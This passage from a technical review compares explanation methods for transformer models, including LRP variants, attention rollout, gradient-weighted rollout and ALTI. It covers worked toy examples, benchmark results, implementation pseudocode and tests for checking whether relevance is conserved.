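| Most relevant masked first (lower is better) | 10.8 → 9.9 | 10.5 → 9.1 | 2.8 → 3.6 |
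| Pixels classified correctly (higher is better) | 72.2 → 72.7 | 72.1 → 73.1 | 74.8 → 76.6 |
| Overlap with the outline (higher is better) | 50.1 → 51.4 | 50.0 → 51.7 | 52.9 → 55.9 |

PA-LRP was consistently better at finding patches that the model could do without, and its maps matched the objects' outlines more closely. It was less reliable at finding the most important patches. It did worse than AttnLRP in three of six comparisons, counting a second version of the masking test that tracked the correct class. Bakish and colleagues describe these losses as small, at most 1.2 points, but for DeiT Tiny the score was about 28% worse. This fits their observation that PA-LRP's maps cover whole objects while AttnLRP's concentrate on a few patches. Covering a whole object helps in a segmentation test even if the model used only part of it.

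Their ablations do not show which of the two changes is responsible, because neither isolates a single change. The position-only variant also keeps only positive relevance, and the other ablation removes the separate sinks, which Bakish and colleagues describe as relying on positive contributions. On movie reviews with LLaMA 2-7B, removing the sinks lowered the activation from 0.796 to 0.759 when adding tokens and from 0.790 to 0.758 when removing tokens. AttnLRP scored 0.779 and 0.777, so without the sinks, positional relevance did not improve on AttnLRP by this measure.

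A comparison with AttnLRP using positive-only summing and no positional rules is missing. It would be especially informative for DeiT, because its learned encodings make the positional rule equivalent to computing relevance after the position vector has been added. If positive-only summing produced most of the gain there, users could get that gain from ordinary AttnLRP scores, but they would lose all evidence against the explained class.

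## Attention rollout and its gradient-weighted versions

CP-LRP and AttnLRP pass relevance through every layer of the model. The main alternative combines the attention maps of successive layers and ignores most other operations. Its simplest form, attention rollout, gives the same map for every class. Gradient-weighted versions are class-specific, but they discard evidence against the class.

### How rollout combines the layers

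An attention map shows how a layer mixes its own input vectors. In the upper layers, these vectors already combine information from many tokens, so attention to the fifth position is not the same as attention to the fifth token. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced attention rollout to trace attention back to the input tokens.

Rollout assumes that each layer mixes its vectors in proportion to the attention weights. It averages these weights over all heads to get a matrix W, whose row j holds the weights that token j gives to every token. Adding the identity matrix I accounts for the residual connection, and halving the result makes each row sum to 1 again:

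A = ½ (I + W)

The method then multiplies the matrices of all L layers:

Rollout = A_L · A_(L−1) · … · A_1

Row j of the product estimates how much each input token contributes to token j's final vector. The multiplication sums over every path from an input token to position j. Many classifiers predict the class from the final vector of an extra classification token, and for these models the explanation is that token's row.

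Suppose a model has two layers and two tokens and bases its prediction on token 1.

| Layer | Attention of token 1 | Attention of token 2 | Row 1 of A | Row 2 of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.9) |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.25, 0.75) |

The rollout scores are

Token 1: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52

Token 2: 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48

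The last layer's attention alone would make token 2 look four times as important as token 1.

The scores depend heavily on the assumption that attention and the residual connection matter equally. If the residual connection supplied 90% of each vector instead of half, the scores would be 0.88 and 0.12. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) criticizes this assumption and cites evidence that attention has much less influence than the residual connection in BERT.

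Rollout also favors early tokens in models that mask later ones, as Abnar and Zuidema warn. With three tokens and two layers in which every token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, the last token's rollout scores are 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44. The first token outranks the second even though every token that can attend to both attends to them equally. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of tokens that each position can attend to.

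"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. It measured how much the prediction changed when a placeholder replaced each token in turn. The rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for the last layer's attention and 0.71 for rollout. But the first layer's attention alone reached 0.69, so combining the layers gained little over using the first one.

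The results were also weaker for sentiment classification with DistilBERT, a pretrained language model. Rollout's correlation with the input gradients was 0.13 there, compared with 0.54 in the small model.

Attention flow, from the same paper, treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest possible flow from each token. It did about as well as rollout or better in these tests, but the computation it requires grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so it is rarely practical for long inputs.

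### Why every class gets the same map

Rollout uses only the attention weights, which are the same for every class and never negative. If a picture contains a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" is therefore identical to the map for "dog". Rollout also cannot give a negative score to a token that lowers the output.

For example, if the second value in the toy head changes from 4 to −1, the weights are still (0.75, 0.25), but the values are now (2, −1) and the output is 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25. The toy head has no residual connection, so rollout needs no identity matrix and returns 0.75 and 0.25, which gives the second token a quarter of the credit even though it lowered the output.

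In text, Chefer and colleagues found that rollout mostly highlighted the separator token, which marks the end of a passage. They developed two methods that use gradients to make the maps depend on the class.

### Relevance times gradient

Their 2020 method replaces each attention weight with its relevance multiplied by its gradient:

Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

Here ∇A holds the derivative of the explained output with respect to each attention weight, R holds the weights' relevance, and ⁺ sets negative entries to zero. The method multiplies the matrices Ā of all layers, as in rollout, and takes the token scores from this product. It runs LRP backward through all the layers only to obtain R, and does not use the relevance that reaches the input.

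The gradient makes the map class-specific and brings in the values, since

∂f/∂A_ji = Σ_p V_ip · ∂f/∂O_jp

An attention weight has a positive gradient if the value it multiplies raises the output, and a negative gradient if that value lowers it.

Multiplying the gradients by relevance can undo this distinction. In the modified toy head, the gradients are 2 and −1. The method starts with a relevance of 1 and gives half to the weights, which receive 0.6 and −0.1. The products are 1.2 and 0.1, so the second token gets a positive score because both of its factors are negative. Achtibat and colleagues make the related objection that the product approximates a squared relevance. In a full model, relevance and gradient can differ in sign because the method keeps only positive contributions in linear layers. Their product is then negative, and setting negative entries to zero removes it.

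Chefer and colleagues tested the method on ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer. They masked 10% to 90% of the pixels in each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, in order of relevance, and measured the area under the accuracy curve. They also compared the maps with object outlines in 4,276 images.

| Method | Most relevant masked first (lower is better) | Least relevant masked first (higher is better) | Pixels classified correctly | Overlap with the outline |
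|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer's attention | 24.0 | 45.6 | 67.8 | 46.4 |
| Attention rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 | 73.5 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.1 | 41.5 | 64.4 | 40.8 |
| LRP down to the pixels | 41.9 | 43.5 | 51.1 | 32.9 |
| LRP down to the last attention map | 19.6 | 50.5 | 76.3 | 57.9 |
| Relevance × gradient | 17.0 | 54.2 | 79.7 | 62.0 |

Grad-CAM is a gradient method developed for older image networks and adapted here to the last attention layer. The LRP results use rules that predate CP-LRP and AttnLRP, so they are not evidence against those methods.

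Relevance × gradient was best on all four measures, but plain rollout was only one point behind when the least relevant pixels were removed first. Combining the layers mattered less than one might expect, since using only the last attention layer, with the same relevance and gradients, still gave an overlap of 59.9.

The method's scores improved by about one point in both masking tests when Chefer and colleagues generated maps for the correct class instead of the predicted one. This small gain confirms that the maps depend on the class.

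They also tested BERT on movie reviews in which people had marked the passages that supported the rating. Each method selected its top 10 to 80 tokens, and relevance × gradient matched the marked passages better than every baseline throughout this range. This test measures agreement with people rather than faithfulness to the model. The paper notes that annotators marked whole sentences, which favors methods that highlight both positive and negative words. A class-specific map can also look odd to a reader. For example, BERT splits "joyless" into "joy" and "less", which supported opposite ratings.

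### Gradient times attention

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, simplify the method by replacing the relevance with the attention weight itself:

Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

The map R starts as the identity matrix I, and each layer updates it by R ← R + Ā · R, which is the same as multiplying it on the left by I + Ā. The method needs only the attention weights and their gradients, not LRP rules.

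In the modified toy head, the gradients are again 2 and −1. Multiplying them by the weights gives 1.5 and −0.25, and setting the negative entry to zero leaves 1.5 and 0.

| Method | Token with value 2 | Token with value −1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Relevance × gradient | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Gradient × attention | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| CP-LRP | 1.5 | −0.25 | 1.25 |

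The map now shows that only the first token supported the output. Before the last step, its entries matched CP-LRP's scores and added up to the output of 1.25. Without the discarded −0.25, the entries no longer add up to the output, and the map no longer shows that the second token opposed it. A user can recover the lost evidence here by explaining the opposite output, −1.25, which gives scores of 0 and 0.25.

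The method sets negative entries to zero before it averages the heads. If one head contributes 1 and another contributes −1 for the same pair of tokens, the effects cancel in the model, but the map shows 0.5.

The scores are also no longer shares of the output when a model has several attention layers. Suppose token X reaches the prediction through one layer with an entry of 0.5, and token Y reaches it through two layers with entries of 0.6 each. Their scores are 0.5 and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Doubling all the logits doubles every gradient and therefore every entry, so the scores become 1.0 and 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. Y now outranks X, even though the order of the classes is unchanged. LRP scores all double together, so their ranking does not change.

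On ViT-Base, the simpler method did about as well as relevance × gradient. It scored 17.3 compared with 17.0 when the most relevant pixels were removed first, and 54.6 compared with 54.2 when the least relevant were removed first. Chefer and colleagues conclude that LRP is unnecessary. That is a fair conclusion for weighting attention maps, which is how they used LRP, but they did not test methods that use the relevance of the input tokens directly as the explanation.

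Much of gradient-weighted rollout's advantage over plain rollout seems to come from class information. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested both methods, among others, on a three-class breast MRI classifier by removing the most relevant patches first. Gradient-weighted rollout scored 0.336 and plain rollout 0.413, where lower is better. Averaging the gradient-weighted maps over all three classes raised their score to 0.409, close to that of plain rollout. The averaged version also used absolute gradients, so part of the decline in performance may come from ignoring the gradients' signs.

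Many later variants weight or combine heads or layers differently. *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (2026) describes GMAR, which weights each head by its gradients before the rollout, and LeGrad, which aggregates the gradients of the attention maps across layers. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (Song, Cui and colleagues, 2024) keeps the relevance × gradient method but uses only heads that follow certain grammatical relations or that usually attend to a fixed relative position. It reports better results than eight baselines on text classification and question answering. However, a model may rely on other heads, which the explanation would then omit.

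### Models with cross-attention

In cross-attention, the queries come from one set of tokens and the keys and values from another. It lets words attend to image patches, for example, or a translation attend to the source sentence. The attention map is then rectangular, so rollout cannot simply multiply it with the other maps.

Chefer and colleagues extended gradient × attention to this case by keeping separate maps for each combination of token types. The maps within a type start as identity matrices, and the maps between types start at zero because no information has passed between them yet. When tokens of type s attend to tokens of type q, the update is

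R_sq ← R_sq + (R̄_ss)ᵀ · Ā · R̄_qq

R̄_ss and R̄_qq describe how tokens of each type have already mixed with one another. To compute each one, the method subtracts the identity matrix from the corresponding map, rescales each row to sum to 1 and adds the identity back. This gives a token's own content the same weight as everything that has been mixed into it.

Suppose the entry in Ā for the word "dog" and patch 3 is 0.4, and earlier layers mixed equal amounts of patches 4 and 5 into patch 3. If the words have not mixed with each other, the update gives "dog" a score of 0.4 for patch 3 and 0.2 each for patches 4 and 5. Another rule covers information that returns to the modality it came from, such as text content that reaches a word through an image patch.

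The gains were large on DETR, an object detector whose decoder uses cross-attention. Chefer and colleagues turned the maps into object outlines for 5,000 images. Their method had an average precision of 13.1, compared with 7.2 for relevance × gradient and 0.1 for rollout. They counted an outline as correct if its overlap with the true one was at least 0.2, instead of the usual 0.5, because the baselines did little better than chance at the stricter threshold.

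The older methods had no rules for cross-attention, so they were adapted to use only the last cross-attention map. The comparison therefore supports the new update rules more than the decision to drop relevance. On text tokens in LXMERT, a model that answers questions about images, both gradient-based methods combined layers by the same rule and gave very similar results.

*GRAF-VLA* (2026) extends gradient-weighted rollout to models that control robots from images and instructions. The existing rules for cross-attention already handle rectangular attention maps, although the paper states that no earlier method does. Its extension to models that run their attention layers repeatedly to produce one action is more clearly new.

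### ALTI and ALTI-Logit

Another way to improve rollout is to replace the attention weights with a measure of what each token's vector contributes. ALTI, the method that Ferrando and colleagues proposed in 2022, starts by writing the output of an attention block as a sum:

y_j = Σ_i T_j(x_i) + bias terms

T_j(x_i) is the vector that token i adds to token j's output after the value and output matrices, the attention weight and the normalization are applied. It includes the residual connection when i = j, so ALTI need not assume that attention and the residual connection matter equally. The sum is exact because ALTI treats the attention weights and the normalization scale as constants, as CP-LRP does.

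ALTI then measures how close each vector is to the total:

c_ji ∝ max(0, ‖y_j‖ − ‖y_j − T_j(x_i)‖)

where ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. It rescales the contributions to sum to 1 for each j and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers, like rollout.

For example, let the output (4, 2) be the sum of (5, 3) and (−1, −1). The output has size 6. The first vector is at distance 2 from it and gets 6 − 2 = 4, while the second is at distance 8 and gets 0, so the first token receives the whole contribution. A measure based only on vector length would give the second token about 20%, even though it opposed the output. ALTI avoids that error, but a contribution of 0 does not show that the token had an opposing effect.

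ALTI is not class-specific. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, address this with ALTI-Logit, which combines ALTI with a split of the logit. The final vector of a language model is the sum of the starting vector and everything that the attention and feed-forward layers added to it. Multiplying each part by u, the column of the final matrix for the predicted word, gives its contribution to the logit:

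logit = x⁰ · u + Σ_l (feed-forward output of layer l) · u + Σ_l Σ_i T_l(x_i) · u

The last term shows how much each input vector of each attention layer added to the logit. ALTI-Logit divides that amount among the original tokens, using ALTI's estimate of how much of each token the vector contains.

In the paper's example, the model predicts "time" after "Once upon a". In one layer, the vectors at the second and third positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the second vector and a quarter of the third, so it receives 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6 from this layer.

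Unlike gradient × attention, ALTI-Logit can produce negative scores, because a vector can lower the logit. It can also explain the difference between two logits. The contributions to the logit depend on the predicted word, but ALTI-Logit traces them back using shares that don't. If the 10 in the example came from a feature that "Once" had supplied, "upon" would still get 5 of it. LRP can separate the two words here because it follows individual entries of the vectors.

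ALTI-Logit also does not trace the feed-forward contributions back to the tokens. Arras and colleagues point out that the token scores add up to the logit only when these contributions are included. If the logit is 8 and the feed-forward layers contribute 3, the token scores add up to 5. Ferrando and colleagues recommend using ALTI-Logit alongside other methods as a debugging tool, not as a definitive explanation.

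### Resolution, coverage and stability

Rollout and its gradient-weighted versions assign one score to each token, so their image maps are coarse. They produce only 14 × 14 scores for a vision transformer that splits a 224 × 224 image into 16 × 16-pixel patches. Chefer and colleagues enlarge this grid to the size of the image by interpolation, which makes it smoother but adds no detail. Achtibat and colleagues criticize the checkerboard patterns in these maps. LRP can continue through the first layer and score individual pixels.

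The methods cannot score neurons either, because an attention map has an entry for each pair of tokens but none for the features inside a token's vector or the neurons of a feed-forward layer. Arras and colleagues note that ALTI-Logit can score attention heads as well as tokens, but not neurons.

Rollout is simple and fast. It needs only the attention weights from an ordinary forward pass, and gradient × attention adds one backward pass. Neither method requires choosing rules for each type of layer or uses divisions that could make the scores explode.

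Rollout's maps are also very stable. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, measured how much the maps of 13 methods changed after a slight change to the image. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, rollout had the lowest score, 0.090, compared with 0.926 for AttnLRP. But stability alone is weak evidence that a method is good, since a map that never changed would score 0. In the same study, the highest point of the rollout map fell inside the box around the object in 64% of images, barely more than the 61% for a random point and below the 83% for AttnLRP.

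Nishankar and colleagues could apply rollout to only one of their seven transformer models. The other six have no classification token from which to read the map, and some use attention within small windows instead of global attention. The researchers also left out AttnLRP for these six models because the AttnLRP software had no rules for their kinds of attention.

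## Computing the scores and checking the computation

Both CP-LRP and AttnLRP amount to Gradient × Input on a slightly modified model. The user picks an output to explain, changes a few lines of the forward pass, runs ordinary backpropagation, multiplies the gradients by the inputs and sums the products for each token. Many mistakes in these steps leave the model's predictions unchanged and still produce a plausible relevance map, so the code needs testing.

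### Choosing the output to explain

The simplest quantity to propagate relevance from is the logit of the predicted class or next token. It works better than the probability because almost no relevance passes back through the final softmax when the predicted probability is close to 1. But a single logit can be hard to interpret. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an input token that raises all the logits equally can get a large relevance score without making the prediction more likely.

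Explaining the difference between two logits removes the contributions they share. Suppose a language model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" or "is", and only three tokens have any relevance.

| Token | Logit of "are" | Logit of "is" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of text | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| "keys" | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| "cabinet" | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Sum | 9.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 |

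In the map for "are", the start token has the most relevance and "cabinet" seems to support the plural. The difference map shows that "keys" determined the verb's number and that "cabinet" supported the singular.

The last column is the first map minus the second. For CP-LRP and AttnLRP, one backward pass from the difference is enough to compute it, because their backward passes are linear in the starting gradient. This does not work for gradient-weighted rollout, which sets negative entries to zero during the computation.

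With only two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two outputs. Ali and colleagues explained this difference, positive minus negative, for a DistilBERT sentiment classifier to look for bias in how it treats names. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. However, common Western male names such as "barry" pushed the output most strongly toward positive, while "chan" and "castro" were among the names that pushed it most strongly toward negative.

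With more than two possible outputs, the map also depends on which alternative the output is compared with. Comparing "are" with "is" highlights the evidence for the plural, while comparing "are" with "were" would highlight the evidence for the present tense.

An answer may also consist of several tokens. Mixtral tends to answer questions in full sentences, so Achtibat and colleagues located the tokens that made up the actual answer, computed a map for each and added the maps. For Flan-T5, which usually gives the answer directly, they explained only the first token.

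A summed map explains the sum of the logits, so an input that supports one answer token and opposes another can have a total relevance near zero. The model also predicts each later answer token from text that includes the earlier ones. If the answer is "Ibn Sina", the generated "Ibn" is an input to the prediction of "Sina" and can receive relevance that would otherwise go to the passage.

### Turning the rules into backpropagation

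On linear layers, Gradient × Input already gives the ε-rule with ε = 0, so only the other operations need changes. Each change detaches some quantity so that no gradient flows through it, which alters the operation's derivative but not its output.

| Operation | Replacement | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | (x − mean) / detach(√(Var + ε)) | constant scale |
| Attention in CP-LRP | detach(A) · V | constant weights |
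| Product a · b in AttnLRP | 0.5·(a·b) + detach(0.5·(a·b)) | uniform rule |
| Activation function g(z) | z · detach(g(z)/z) | identity rule |
| Softmax in AttnLRP | no change | softmax rule |

RMSNorm works like LayerNorm without the mean. AttnLRP uses the product replacement for queries times keys, for weights times values, and for gates.

Arras and colleagues prove that these replacements reproduce the explicit rules. The proof for the uniform rule takes three lines. Let y be the replaced product and let R stand for a value times its derivative:

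∂f/∂a = 0.5 · b · ∂f/∂y

R(a) = a · ∂f/∂a = 0.5 · (a · b) · ∂f/∂y

R(a) = 0.5 · y · ∂f/∂y = 0.5 · R(y)

The first line holds because the detached half has a derivative of zero. The last line holds because the two halves still add up to a · b. By symmetry, b also receives half.

The activation function needs a special case at z = 0, where g(z)/z is undefined. Arras and colleagues suggest setting the output to a constant zero at that point. This is correct for GELU and SiLU, which output zero there and so have no relevance to pass on.

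The γ-rule for image transformers can be implemented in the same way. For a positive output z_j, let p_j = z_j + γ Σ_k c_kj⁺, where c_kj⁺ are the positive contributions, and replace z_j with p_j · detach(z_j/p_j). The linear layer then needs extra matrix multiplications to separate positive from negative contributions. Arras and colleagues prove the related case in which only positive contributions count.

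Fused attention implementations such as FlashAttention compute the whole attention step at once without exposing the attention weights, so the weights cannot be detached. Achtibat and colleagues therefore did not use FlashAttention in their benchmarks.

Both CP-LRP and AttnLRP can still be computed with a fused attention step, because their rules only rescale the gradients that leave the attention head. Detaching the queries and keys before the fused step gives CP-LRP. For AttnLRP, the gradient is halved at the values and quartered at the queries and keys, whose relevance passes through two halved products. In the toy head, Gradient × Input gave −0.41 to the query, −0.41 to the first key, and 1.5 and 1.0 to the values. Rescaling these gives the AttnLRP scores of −0.10, −0.10, 0.75 and 0.50.

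### From gradients to token scores

A token enters the model as an integer, which has no useful derivative. As LXT's *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version* explains, one therefore converts the tokens to embedding vectors first and computes relevance for those. The whole procedure looks like this:

```
half(y) = 0.5 * y + detach(0.5 * y)

# changes inside the model
normalize(x)    = (x - mean(x)) / detach(std(x)) * gain + offset
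activate(z)     = z * detach(g(z) / z)                  # 0 where z = 0
attend(Q, K, V) = detach(softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d)) V          # CP-LRP
attend(Q, K, V) = half(softmax(half(Q Kᵀ) / √d) V)      # AttnLRP

# for each text
E      = embeddings(tokens), with gradients switched on
logits = model(E)
target = logits[last, "are"] - logits[last, "is"]
backpropagate from target
score[t] = sum over d of E[t, d] * E.grad[t, d]
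```

The last line sums the relevance of the entries in a token's vector, keeping their signs. If two entries have relevances of 3 and −2.5, the token's score is 0.5. Taking absolute values first would give 5.5, and the scores would no longer be shares of the output. A word's score is likewise the sum of its tokens' scores, and a pixel's score is the sum of the relevances of its three color channels.

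If the model adds position vectors to the embeddings, computing relevance after the addition includes the position vectors' share. Ali and colleagues did this when they tested conservation.

Positive and negative scores for the same input feature can cancel when averaged over many samples. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, use LRP to find which past values of a time series influence later ones. They average the absolute relevance over samples, which shows how strong an influence is but not its direction.

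### Software

LXT, the AttnLRP team's library, comes in two versions. The efficient version uses the Gradient × Input form and patches existing model code. Users are instructed to apply the patch before running the model. The slower, explicit version replaces every operation with one that computes relevance. It includes modified copies of LLaMA 2, T5 and Mixtral 8x7b.

The steps for the two versions are easy to confuse. In the explicit version, the backward pass starts from the logit's value, as in the example code of LXT's *Latent Feature Attribution*, and the stored gradient is already the relevance. In the efficient version, the backward pass starts from 1, and the user multiplies the stored gradient by the embedding. Starting the efficient version from a logit of 8 makes every score eight times too large, and starting it from a negative logit reverses all the signs.

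The efficient version supports LLaMA 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers. LXT's list of models recommends contrastive explanations, such as logit differences, for GPT-2 and marks Qwen 3 as experimental because its scores lean toward the first token. According to LXT's documentation, LRP is patented and free only for personal and scientific use.

LRPx, the toolbox by Arras and colleagues, computes both CP-LRP and AttnLRP with the detach method. For AttnLRP, its median speedup over LXT was 1.83 to 1.98 times on BERT and 1.54 to 1.61 times on Llama-3.2-1B, measured over 1,000 sentences on two types of GPU. The comparison used LXT's explicit computation, so the speedup probably does not extend to LXT's efficient version, which works much like LRPx.

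A third tool, DynamicLRP, defines rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, and applies them to the computation graph that PyTorch records for backpropagation (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025, *Always Keep Your Promises*). A new architecture therefore needs no new code if all its operations already have rules.

The graph stores only the values needed to compute gradients. The derivative of a + b does not depend on a or b, so PyTorch discards both, but a rule that divides relevance between them needs their values. DynamicLRP postpones the calculation, continues down the graph until it finds stored values from which it can recompute a and b, and then completes the postponed steps. The detach method avoids this problem because an addition passes its gradient on unchanged.

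In 15 models for text, images, audio and other data, the rules covered 31,440 of 31,465 graph nodes, or 99.92%. The exceptions were one weight-normalization node in an audio model and 24 nodes in Mamba that split tensors. A covered node has a rule, but that rule may not give a good explanation. For example, Lee and Millan Arias suggest handling addition by splitting relevance among the terms according to their absolute size, which gives a term positive relevance even if it lowered the sum.

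The scores were tested on four models. On SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short passages, the highest-scoring token was part of the correct answer for 93.70% of questions with RoBERTa-large and 95.06% with Flan-T5-large. For two image models, the test measured the area between two curves, one for hiding the least relevant parts of the image first and one for hiding the most relevant first.

| Model | Tool | Area (higher is better) | Iterations per second | Peak memory |
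|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | AttnLRP software | 1.46 | 6.02 | 0.96 GB |
| ViT-B/16 | DynamicLRP | 1.46 | 9.74 | 1.6 GB |
| VGG16 | Zennit | 1.69 | 29.41 | 1.4 GB |
| VGG16 | DynamicLRP | 1.77 | 21.79 | 2.3 GB |

Zennit is a general LRP library, and VGG16 is an older image network without attention. DynamicLRP matched or slightly exceeded the specialized tools but used more memory. In the ViT test it skipped the softmax, as CP-LRP does, so the result provides no evidence about the softmax rule. There is little reason to switch from LXT to DynamicLRP for a model that LXT supports. DynamicLRP is more useful for unusual architectures, though its rule for additions is worth checking first.

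### Time and memory

An LRP explanation takes one forward and one backward pass, regardless of the number of tokens in the text. In the sentiment model of Ali and colleagues, computing a CP-LRP explanation took half as long as making a prediction.

Perturbation methods run the model again for every change to the input. The least computationally demanding ones suppress one token at a time, which takes 4,096 forward passes for a text that fills LLaMA 2's context. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by hiding random combinations of inputs, needs even more computation. Achtibat and colleagues ran it with 2,000 samples per image and left it out of their tests on large language models because of the computation required.

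LRP needs much more memory than a forward pass alone because its backward pass uses activations from every layer. Gradient checkpointing reduces this by storing the activations of only some layers and recomputing the others when the backward pass reaches them. In a 64-layer model, storing every eighth layer's activations and recomputing eight layers at a time keeps about 16 layers' activations in memory at once instead of 64.

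| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Memory for activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 1 | 1 | grows with the number of layers |
| LRP with checkpointing | 2 | 1 | grows with its square root |
| Suppressing one token at a time | one per token | 0 | constant |

Checkpointing does not always save enough memory. On a machine with four 40 GB GPUs, Achtibat and colleagues could use one-token perturbation to explain the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model at the full context length, but AttnLRP ran out of memory even with checkpointing. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take up about 140 of the 160 GB. Perturbation is therefore the fallback when memory is short, and also when the user can query a model but cannot access its gradients.

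Freezing the model's parameters, as LXT's BERT example does, saves memory because PyTorch then computes no gradients for the weights.

Explaining several outputs separately takes one backward pass for each, so it takes many passes to find how every token position in one layer depends on every position in an earlier layer. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), a study of why language models fail on realistic benchmarks, processes B targets per batch, which reduces the number of backward passes for n targets from n to about n/B. Larger batches need more memory, so the gain is smallest for the models that are hardest to fit in memory.

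### Checking the output and the sum

The first check is to compare the logits of the original and modified models on the same text. They should match up to rounding error. If they don't, one of the replacements is wrong. For example, leaving out the detached half of a product halves the product in the forward pass.

This check cannot detect a missing or misplaced detach, because detaching never changes a value in the forward pass. If a patch fails to take effect at all, the logits still match, and the scores are those of plain Gradient × Input. Computing the plain scores separately and checking that they differ from the patched model's scores can reveal this failure.

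A conservation test catches many of these errors. If the attention weights are held constant and all biases are set to zero, including the offsets in the normalization layers, the token scores must add up to the logit. The model will predict poorly without its biases, but the test still works because the sum only has to match the altered model's logit. One can also keep the biases, multiply each by its gradient and add the products to the token scores, and the total must then equal the unaltered model's logit.

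AttnLRP fails this test even when the code is correct, because the softmax remainder absorbs relevance. One can still test everything except the attention rule by temporarily treating the attention weights as constants and checking the sum. The attention rule can be tested on the toy head, where the correct scores are known.

A single example can pass the test by luck, so it is better to plot many. Ali and colleagues drew one point per example, with the model's output on one axis and the sum of the scores on the other. If relevance is conserved, the points lie on the diagonal, as they nearly did for CP-LRP. Attention rollout, attention flow and gradient × attention failed the test on the movie reviews, as expected, because their scores are not shares of the output.

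The way the points miss the diagonal can help to locate the error. These are likely causes when the scores should follow CP-LRP:

| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Constant distance from the diagonal | a bias in the final layer |
| Sums near zero, or falling as the output rises | normalization scale not detached |
| Points on a parabola | backward pass started from the logit instead of 1 |
| Sums scattered and often too large | gates counted twice |
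| Small, irregular gaps | biases inside the model, or the position vectors' share |

### Numerical problems and the start token

Enormous scores suggest a division by a number near zero, as with the identity rule at the softmax. The detach method removes most divisions from the backward pass, but the activation function's g(z)/z remains. For SiLU, detaching σ(z) avoids that division. In explicit implementations, a larger ε can hide exploding scores, but it also absorbs relevance wherever a denominator is small.

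Large scores can be correct, since real contributions can nearly cancel at a residual connection. Recording the largest absolute relevance in each layer helps distinguish these scores from errors. A jump of many orders of magnitude at one operation suggests that its rule is faulty.

Numerical precision seems to matter little for the ranking of tokens. Arras and colleagues used double precision for five of their six models and the 16-bit format bfloat16 for the largest, and found that precision had almost no effect on their accuracy measures. Achtibat and colleagues used bfloat16 throughout, because its wide range prevents overflow, and also compressed Mixtral's linear weights to 4 bits. They left open how this compression affects the scores.

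Precision matters more for the conservation test than for the maps. Near 100, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are 0.5 apart, so if scores of about 100 and −99 should add up to 1, rounding alone can cause a large error in the sum. It is safer to run the test in single or double precision and use bfloat16 only for the maps.

A large score on the start token is harder to interpret. CP-LRP produced one in the Everest example, and Arras and colleagues saw the same with ALTI-Logit on Llama-3.2-1B. In their comparison, AttnLRP concentrated more on the verb's subject. The large score may be an artifact of the rules, but it may also reflect a real contribution to the output, because the start token is often an attention sink and its value vector can affect the result.

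A quick way to investigate a large relevance score on the start token is to explain the difference between two logits. If the score nearly disappears, the token was raising both logits by similar amounts and explains little about the model's choice between them. If the score stays large, the conservation test can rule out some coding errors, but it can't rule out a propagation rule that conserves relevance and still assigns it to the wrong token. Omitting the start token from the heatmap makes the other tokens' colors stronger, but doesn't return its relevance to the words it may belong to.

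## Tests that remove tokens or pixels in order of relevance

In published perturbation tests, CP-LRP and AttnLRP usually rank tokens and pixels better than attention maps, attention rollout and plain Gradient × Input. AttnLRP has done better than CP-LRP on language models. On image models the two are nearly equal, and the rule for linear layers matters far more than the choice between them. These results depend on how a test removes an input, and most of them come from teams that were testing their own method.

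### Two curves and the area between them

A perturbation test produces two curves of the model's output, one for removing the most relevant inputs first and one for removing the least relevant first. With a good ranking, the first curve falls quickly and the second stays high until many inputs have been removed.

Suppose three tokens contribute 6, 1 and −2 to an output that would be 0 without them, so the output is 5. The table compares the correct ranking of the tokens with one that ignores the signs of their contributions.

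| Ranking | Most relevant removed first | Mean | Least relevant removed first | Mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 1, −2 (correct) | 5, −1, −2, 0 | 0.5 | 5, 7, 6, 0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 6, −2, 1 (by absolute size) | 5, −1, 1, 0 | 1.25 | 5, 4, 6, 0 | 3.75 | 2.5 |

With the correct ranking, removing the least relevant token raises the output from 5 to 7, because that token was evidence against the explained output. A method that never assigns negative relevance cannot rank such tokens last.

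Achtibat and colleagues define the area under a curve as the mean output,

A = (1/N) · Σ_k f(x_k)

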